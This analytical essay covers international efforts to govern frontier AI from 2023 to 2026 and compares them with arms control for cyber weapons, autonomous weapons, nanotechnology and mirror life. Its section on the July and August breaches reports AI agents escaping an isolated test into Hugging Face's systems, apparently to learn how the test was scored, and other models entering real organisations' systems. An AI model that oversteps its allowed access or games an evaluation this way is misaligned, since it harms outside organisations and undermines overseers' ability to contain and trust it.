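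Critics thought the companies had gained too much. If the danger lay in future models, governments needed the firms building them at the talks, and could put off regulating products already on sale. The government denied that effective altruists had shaped its policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and effective altruist, doubted that the movement's lobbying had improved and thought the world had simply become more dangerous.

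Intelligence advice entered the public argument late. On 26 October the UK government published a paper on frontier AI that drew partly on assessments by the intelligence agencies. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given the same day, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and called losing control of AI completely an extreme and very unlikely case. He also quoted the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The summit was a week away, so the published assessments supported a decision he had already made. Ministers may have seen earlier versions in private.

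British officials borrowed warnings from other fields, and they also modelled their AI taskforce on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The taskforce's powers were similarly limited. It could hire experts and spend money quickly, but it couldn't compel a company to do anything.

### What governments signed at Bletchley

Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak wanted governments to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely got this wording in the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November, which says that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

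Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. Some British Conservatives, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, had wanted Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. He answered that any serious strategy for AI had to try to involve all the leading AI powers.

According to the UK government's summary of the summit, the signatories committed to further work on a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The declaration did not limit any model, create an inspectorate or set a deadline for anything except further summits.

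On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release, and leading companies supported the arrangement. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* lists this among the main results, along with a permanent British AI Safety Institute and a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio. It adds that the report's advisory panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Although diplomats had heard months of talk about nuclear war, they copied a body that summarises research rather than one that inspects nuclear plants.

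Sunak said that the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023). Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, called the progress limited but meaningful and noted that the companies' promise of early access came with few details. TIME reports that British officials soon asked for the models' weights, which the companies regarded as their most valuable property and refused to hand over. The officials dropped the request and admitted privately that it had been a mistake. They settled for testing models on the companies' computers, on condition that the companies kept no logs of the tests.

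The US government never fully supported Sunak's emphasis. On the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris argued in a speech in London that present harms can also be existential for their victims, such as an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, and the United States announced its own safety institute that week.

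### From Seoul to Delhi

| Summit | Official theme | Who signed the main statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
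| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

Catastrophic risk was still a main subject in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper, these promises went further than anything governments had accepted for themselves, but each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

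The French hosts of the Paris meeting renamed it the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. JD Vance, the new American vice president, told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and spoke about opportunity instead. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain complained that it contained too little about national security. Three days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

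Rivalry probably explains more of this change than any new evidence about risk. Three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. American officials became less willing to slow their own companies down, and European governments feared having no large AI companies. France also had a promising AI company, Mistral, and plenty of nuclear electricity to offer data centres.

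The companies also changed what they asked for. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, points out that within fifteen months Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. It also argues that the emphasis on existential risk in 2023 drew attention away from existing harms and from enforcing existing laws. That emphasis may have taken officials' time away from both, but the 2023 summit seems a poor explanation for the deregulation that followed, which also removed rules about bias and fraud.

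Early tests may also have reassured governments. The British institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra model before its release and found no significant risks beyond those already known, according to two of TIME's sources. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, but it often kept the results private and did not say whether companies had acted on them. Ministers who wanted to keep catastrophic risk on the agenda could not cite any published finding as alarming as the speeches of 2023.

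At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the Indian hosts concentrated on access to computing, economic development and investment. India's technology minister counted roughly $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". The United States nonetheless signed the summit's voluntary declaration. Many more governments signed it than had signed at Bletchley, perhaps because it was mostly about sharing AI's benefits, which gave poorer countries far more reason to attend.

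### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and write an annual report on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year. The Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Neither can give orders, and the panel's reports must not prescribe policies.

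The UN's AI bodies owe more to climate science and development policy than to arms control. Many governments had no part in the rich countries' testing arrangements and wanted a forum that included them. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two years earlier the United States had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote.

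### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. The fear was that anyone with such a model could break into banks, hospitals or power companies faster than those institutions could repair their systems. Within days the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the chief executives of large American banks to discuss it.

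On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that provided for government review of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then limited Mythos to trusted partners such as technology companies and banks, and that it added another 150 organisations on the day of the order. Anthropic and OpenAI called the order an important step. Google also welcomed it, as did Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, though he had criticisms.

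The order was a partial change of direction for a president who had revoked Biden's. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists the order's goals as promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation, and describes a collaborative effort to protect government and private computer systems. The federal government had also tested models before. TIME reports that the American safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models before release.

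People could understand this danger without an analogy with nuclear weapons. Anthropic told officials that it had built an AI system it was afraid to sell, and the banks and technology companies with access could check whether the weaknesses were real. Frisch and Peierls had given British officials a similarly checkable claim in 1940, when they estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. The subject also belonged to departments that already worried about hackers, so they could act without first deciding whether AI might cause human extinction.

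### The breaches of July and August

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an American group that evaluates advanced models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

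At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. In September it disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites and soon afterwards paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press. No one is known to have died in any of these incidents, and the companies reported most of them themselves.

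The immediate official response was to investigate. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. At the end of that month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was examining several AI companies. Axios reported that the commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it may not have been a response to the breach.

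The incidents gave leaders who already wanted to talk a specific question to discuss, which was whom to call when an AI agent crosses into a network in another country. That is a much narrower subject for diplomats than the risk of extinction.

### September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies agreed. Trump disagreed, and by 14 September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

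American and Chinese officials were already preparing for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the exchanges on AI during trade talks as candid and constructive. Arms-control negotiators had usually discussed nuclear weapons separately from trade, but here the same delegations discussed both AI and trade. Bessent became the main American spokesman on both.

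On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on dangers that could affect every country. Britain had chaired the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, four months before Bletchley, and a co-founder of Anthropic had spoken at it. Governments had evidently come to want company heads as expert witnesses. But a briefing does not commit anyone to act, and the United States and China can each veto any Council decision.

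Two days later Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue on AI and the channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had promised the dialogue would meet by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, called the November meeting the "next exchange", which fits the Xinhua report that the two teams had already begun. The incident channel came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach and, like the hotline of 1963, required little of either side. Bessent later said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding.

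Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government with that concern can still agree to exchange information, since it can do so without slowing its companies down.

On 29 September the White House issued an executive order and an accord with AI companies. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes the accord as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the president. The accord included independent audits to check whether AI systems work as intended, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice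 President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

Industry requests seem to have influenced the White House, although it granted them only in part. The accord adopted Amodei's idea of independent audits but left out the slowdown. It also let a president who opposed new rules show worried voters that he had acted.

The executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the White House credited Trump and Xi with choosing the term. Trump had first suggested it to calm industry leaders' concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. It is a strange term for calming concerns, because campaigners such as ControlAI use "superintelligence"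 for what they want governments to prevent. Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

### Shenzhen and the weeks that followed

The public was more worried than the president. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, taken just before the accord, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports these results but cautions that the poll doesn't show which rules people would support. In November the Republicans lost control of the House of Representatives. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), said voters had made their poor opinion of AI clear in those elections.

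Bessent set out the plan for the dialogue with China on 10 November. The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Nine days later, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. On the same trip he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, which are compatible with his opposition to globalist regulation only if each government applies them to itself.

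The two governments also described their Shenzhen talks differently. Bessent reported an understanding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries his account beside Xinhua's, in which Xi proposed that the countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's wording is broader and could also cover civilian models. Two years earlier, in Lima, Xi and Biden had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House had put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of weapon but is less well documented.

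China's public case for cooperation is more about access than catastrophe. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi urged countries in July to use open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". A government short of advanced chips has good reasons to make that argument, and Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would keep restricting their sale to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who thought the two sides might start with farm trade because it was easier than AI or chips.

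The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Andy Burnham's warning of 30 November was the step that year most clearly based on a government's own expert advice, which came from the AI Security Institute. Sunak had created the institute three years earlier because he didn't want companies to be the only judges of their models.

### Which steps bind anyone

| Step | Legal effect by early December 2026 |
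|---|---|
| Declarations of the four AI summits | None |
| Company promises in Seoul and at the White House | None by themselves |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | The UN must run them, but governments may ignore them |
| Trump's orders of June and September | They direct federal agencies |
| US and China dialogue and incident channel | No treaty; either government can stop taking part |
| American controls on chip exports | Exporters who break them face fines or prison |
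| AI laws in California, New York and the EU | Developers have legal duties, with New York's starting in January 2027 |
| British proposal for a G20 compact | None until governments agree on a text |

The strictest measures in the table came from national, state or European law. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of Senate Bill 53, and the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The chip controls have the most serious penalties, but they are mainly meant to keep China from catching up. They may slow the spread of dangerous models, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the United States is sincere when it talks of shared risk.

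The Trump administration has used legal pressure mostly against state rules. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts to override those laws had not been statutes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no power to remove state laws on his own. But the pressure can work without a court ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado, the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before a judge decided the case.

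The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, has sponsors from both parties. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. California's law already covers openness about risks and incident reporting. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed that federal law should instead set a minimum, so that states could keep stricter rules. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which improves her chances there. In his second essay on the subject, published in November, Amodei asked for compulsory risk assessments and audits, and for a ban on developing or deploying advanced models that fail safety requirements. Congress had enacted none of these measures by the start of December.

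## Which conditions separate the risks governments negotiate on from those they do not

By early December 2026 governments had been meeting on advanced AI for three years, but rival powers had accepted no binding limits on it. Talks on cyber weapons and autonomous weapons have gone on much longer with a similar result. Governments have not negotiated at all on two other possible catastrophic risks, self-replicating nanomachines and mirror-image bacteria. These cases help show which conditions matter, because a condition shared by every successful treaty explains little if the failures shared it too.

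### Cyber weapons

Commentators had warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since about 1991. In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals or shut down the power grid across much of the country, and called the result a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He wanted Congress to pass a bill to protect power, water and other essential services. The Senate had blocked the bill that August, after business groups objected, and blocked it again in November. President Obama then ordered officials to draw up voluntary standards.

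Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, examined the comparison between cyber weapons and the atomic bomb in "Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?" (2011). He thought the nuclear danger was much greater, since a nuclear war could destroy civilisation, while the loss of computer networks might set the economy back to the 1990s. But he concluded from Cold War diplomacy that rivals should start by cooperating on dangers that outsiders pose to both of them. The superpowers had worked together against the spread of the bomb, and governments might do the same against criminals and terrorists online.

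Governments have roughly followed that order. Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 and later pressed for a treaty. The United States and its allies replied that existing law applied, and suspected that Moscow wanted a pretext for censorship. In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's essential services. That December hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack. The UN adopted a binding convention in December 2024, but it covers cybercrime rather than military conduct.

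### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. In 2009 four academics founded a committee to press for limits on such weapons, but the large humanitarian organisations took little interest. Human Rights Watch took up the cause in November 2012. In April 2013 a coalition of campaign groups called for a ban before armies had fully autonomous weapons, and in May 2014 governments held their first UN talks on them in Geneva.

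The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied why campaigners adopt some causes and ignore others that seem as serious. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014) she argues that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Once Human Rights Watch or the Red Cross adopts an issue, smaller groups, donors and diplomats take it seriously. The gatekeepers consider how much harm is at stake, but also whether the issue suits their existing work and who else is campaigning on it. The timing of the Geneva talks fits her account well, but she explains how issues get onto agendas, not what governments will accept once they meet.

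Governments have accepted very little on autonomous weapons. Any member can block a decision in the Geneva talks, and several military powers, including the United States, Russia, India and Israel, have resisted a ban. In 2019 the talks produced eleven non-binding guiding principles. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, to hold more discussions. There was still no treaty at the end of 2025. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal to ban the use of such weapons without human involvement and to agree on levels of autonomy. Governments would have to define those levels before anyone could tell which weapons a ban covered.

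Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, under the same UN convention, before any army had put them into general use, and campaigners often point to this ban. But a blinding laser is a separate device, and armies had plenty of other ways to disable soldiers, whereas autonomy is largely software that a government can add to the missiles, drones and ships it already has.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He worried that some might escape and multiply until they consumed the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo". In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, cited this danger in *Wired* magazine and asked scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

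In 2003 the US Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology and asked for a study that would consider self-replicating machines. The next year Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering told their government that they had found no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about tiny manufactured particles that companies were already putting into products and that might be toxic. Governments later met to discuss those particles and wrote fairly ordinary rules for them.

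The grey goo claim failed mainly because so many experts thought it impossible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that Drexler's machines could never work. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and a colleague wrote that manufacturers would not need machines that could multiply in the wild. Nobody had a device that officials could test, and no rival was known to be building one.

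### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill bacteria might be unable to infect it.

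In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded such organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis, set out in a 299-page technical report, changed their minds. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and asked scientists not to make one without convincing evidence that it would be safe. They didn't object to research on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down.

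The danger is plausible but unproven, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. It would find fewer usable nutrients than an ordinary bacterium does. British scientific advisers, cited in kz24.news's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, also noted that a mirrored structure might hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

Most of the meetings since then have been for scientists and policy specialists. One brought together more than 150 experts at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, according to Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning*. Another took place in Singapore in September 2026. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) lists several that one organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has supported or planned to support, so the number of meetings is weaker evidence of independent concern than it looks. People from outside the original group have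 joined in, however. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The World Health Organization explained in February 2026 why mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

Governments have done less. The Biologist notes, with some disappointment, that Britain's public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk". The Ukrainian report *Дзеркальне життя*, from РБК-Україна, cites a mention of "mirror organisms" in American government documents and suggests that the White House may be preparing restrictions. The Biological Weapons Convention already covers mirror germs made as weapons, but not the peaceful research that worries the scientists. Its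 members could address this research at their next review conference, expected in 2027 according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern*.

### Inspectors who see too much

Arms races are expensive for both sides, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to stop, yet they seldom do. A government could address fears of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also see enough to help their own country win a war. Zaidi and Dafoe found the same problem in the atomic talks of 1946, but Coe and Vaynman turn it into a general model.

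In their model, one state may arm in secret and another offers it concessions not to. A deal without inspectors can hold only if the first state expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In one period, λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the other side can withdraw. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the discount factor for the future, a number below 1.

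A state has to watch its rival more closely when the rival can arm faster in secret. Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 5 and k is 0.1. The deal needs about a 10% chance of detection if a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and a 56% chance of detection if the chance of success is 30%.

Spies and satellites may provide enough monitoring to deter cheating on an agreement. If they don't, the state has to admit inspectors, but if it shows them too much, the other side would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe.

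Between the world wars, France wanted thorough inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain refused them for fear of exposing its weaknesses. The powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.

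Coe and Vaynman support these accounts with government records, which makes their theory more convincing than one that only fits the outcomes. But the theory may understate the role of politics. Soviet leaders accepted inspectors in the 1980s partly because they had stopped believing their generals' objections. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives such changes more weight, arguing that a new leader or social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement.

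### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a technology's civilian uses affect how much inspectors need to see and how many secrets they might expose. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so foreign governments can count battleships from a distance. A nuclear plant may serve either purpose, so inspectors have to go inside, but they will learn little about tanks or aircraft. The prospects for an agreement are worst when military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and the technology is used everywhere.

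They checked this against 24 military technologies. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, from about 1970, space technology all fell into the worst group. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed partly because any spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle.

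Vaynman's two theories differ on why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in 1972. She and Coe credit better satellites. She and Volpe note that American satellites could already find Soviet launch sites in 1962, and they point instead to the later move of missiles into underground silos, where nobody could mistake them for space rockets. Both changes probably helped, but they came too close together for historians to measure how much each contributed.

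The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory poorly, because governments agreed to it even though the theory puts biological weapons in the group least suited to arms control. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty as support because nobody could verify compliance. That seems generous, since governments still agreed to a binding ban in 1972, and the difficulty of inspection only kept it from being enforceable.

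They expect AI to join the worst group too, and suggest that governments limit how armies use it rather than what they may own. The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, about keeping people in charge of major military actions, is one such limit. Its weakness is that a rival might learn of a violation only after the attack.

### Too early or too late

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, extends the Collingridge dilemma from national politics to diplomacy. When a technology is new, governments are uncertain about it, and the few countries that have it want different rules from everyone else, so governments agree only on weak ones. Stronger rules become possible as the technology spreads and governments learn more about it. But by then it is entrenched, and the new treaties mostly turn the old voluntary rules into law.

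His early-stage example is synthetic biology, where governments have produced guidelines and non-binding decisions. He uses nuclear safety as the late-stage example, arguing that even Chernobyl led governments to make existing guidelines binding without changing much of their content. He thinks they would otherwise have created stronger international oversight, but nobody can observe what they would have done. They may instead have disliked having foreign inspectors in their power stations, as they had before there was any nuclear industry to protect.

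Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct on mirror life and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, as a step towards government action. If the theory is right that early rules tend to survive, a weak code could become a weak treaty. But a voluntary rule against making mirror bacteria is already as strict as its supporters want, so they would succeed if it became law unchanged.

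### The cases side by side

In the table below, "agreement between rivals" means that the main rivals wanted much the same restriction when they negotiated. The entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Case | Demonstrated mass harm | Distinct object to control | Military value | Agreement between rivals | Verifiability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Yes | Yes: uranium, plutonium and plants | Very high | No | Poor without access to Soviet territory | UN commission, no limits |
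| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Yes | Yes: the same materials | Very high, but five states kept theirs | Yes | Good at declared plants | Binding treaty |
| Superpower missiles, 1972 and 1987 | Yes, from nuclear bombs | Yes: missiles and launchers | Very high | Yes | Good, by satellite and later inspectors | Binding limits |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Some, in wartime China, but little known | Partly: it depends on purpose | Low for the United States | Yes, on paper | Poor | Binding ban, no inspectors |
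| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | Mostly: stocks and listed chemicals | Low for the great powers | Yes | Fairly good | Binding ban with inspectors |
| Cyber weapons | No mass deaths; billions in damage | No | High | No | Very poor | UN talks, voluntary norms |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | High | No | Poor | UN talks, voluntary principles |
| Grey goo | No | None exists | None shown | Never tested | Unknown | No negotiations |
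| Mirror life | No | Yes in principle: a living mirror cell | Probably low | Not yet tested | Uncertain | Warnings, no negotiations |
| Frontier AI | No | Partly: chips, but not copies | High | On talking, not on limits | Poor for models, better for chips | Summits and dialogue, no binding limits between rivals |

Military interest is a better guide than demonstrated harm to whether governments will meet about a technology. In all eight cases where they met, some army had the technology or wanted it, and no army is known to want grey goo or mirror life. Governments have met on cyber weapons, autonomous weapons and AI without any mass deaths. Somebody also had to press for a meeting, as Russia did on cyber weapons, Human Rights Watch on autonomous weapons and Sunak on AI.

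Binding limits follow a different pattern. In each of the four cases that produced them, the strongest powers gave up little, or could check on each other, or both. Neither condition held for atomic energy in 1946, and neither holds for cyber weapons, autonomous weapons or AI today. This is close to what Coe and Vaynman predict, because a state with little reason to cheat needs little monitoring. A distinct object to restrict probably helps, since all four treaties had one to some degree, but it wasn't enough for atomic energy in 1946. Agreement between rivals matches the outcomes perfectly, but it is so close to being the outcome itself that it explains very little.

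For AI, verification is the condition researchers can do most to change. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has an equivalent test for what an AI system might do. But even good verification isn't enough to make an agreement last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

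Ten cases can't establish much. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten. The cases also aren't independent. Washington and Moscow were the main parties to most of them, negotiators in the 1960s knew why the Baruch Plan had failed, and people who want an AI treaty copy the nuclear ones. Knowing what happened also makes it hard to judge military value impartially, as with the biological weapons that Nixon gave up. The table includes only dangers that somebody raised publicly, so it omits those that nobody noticed.

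Mirror life may be the most informative case because the theories make different predictions about it. Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that an enforceable ban is unlikely, since the same laboratories could make mirror drugs and mirror cells. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that a ban is more likely, since a government would gain little from secretly making a germ that could kill its own people. Rabitz's theory suggests that governments will agree early only on something weak. A binding ban before anyone has made a mirror cell would also show that governments can negotiate on a catastrophic risk from a technology that has killed nobody and that no army wants.
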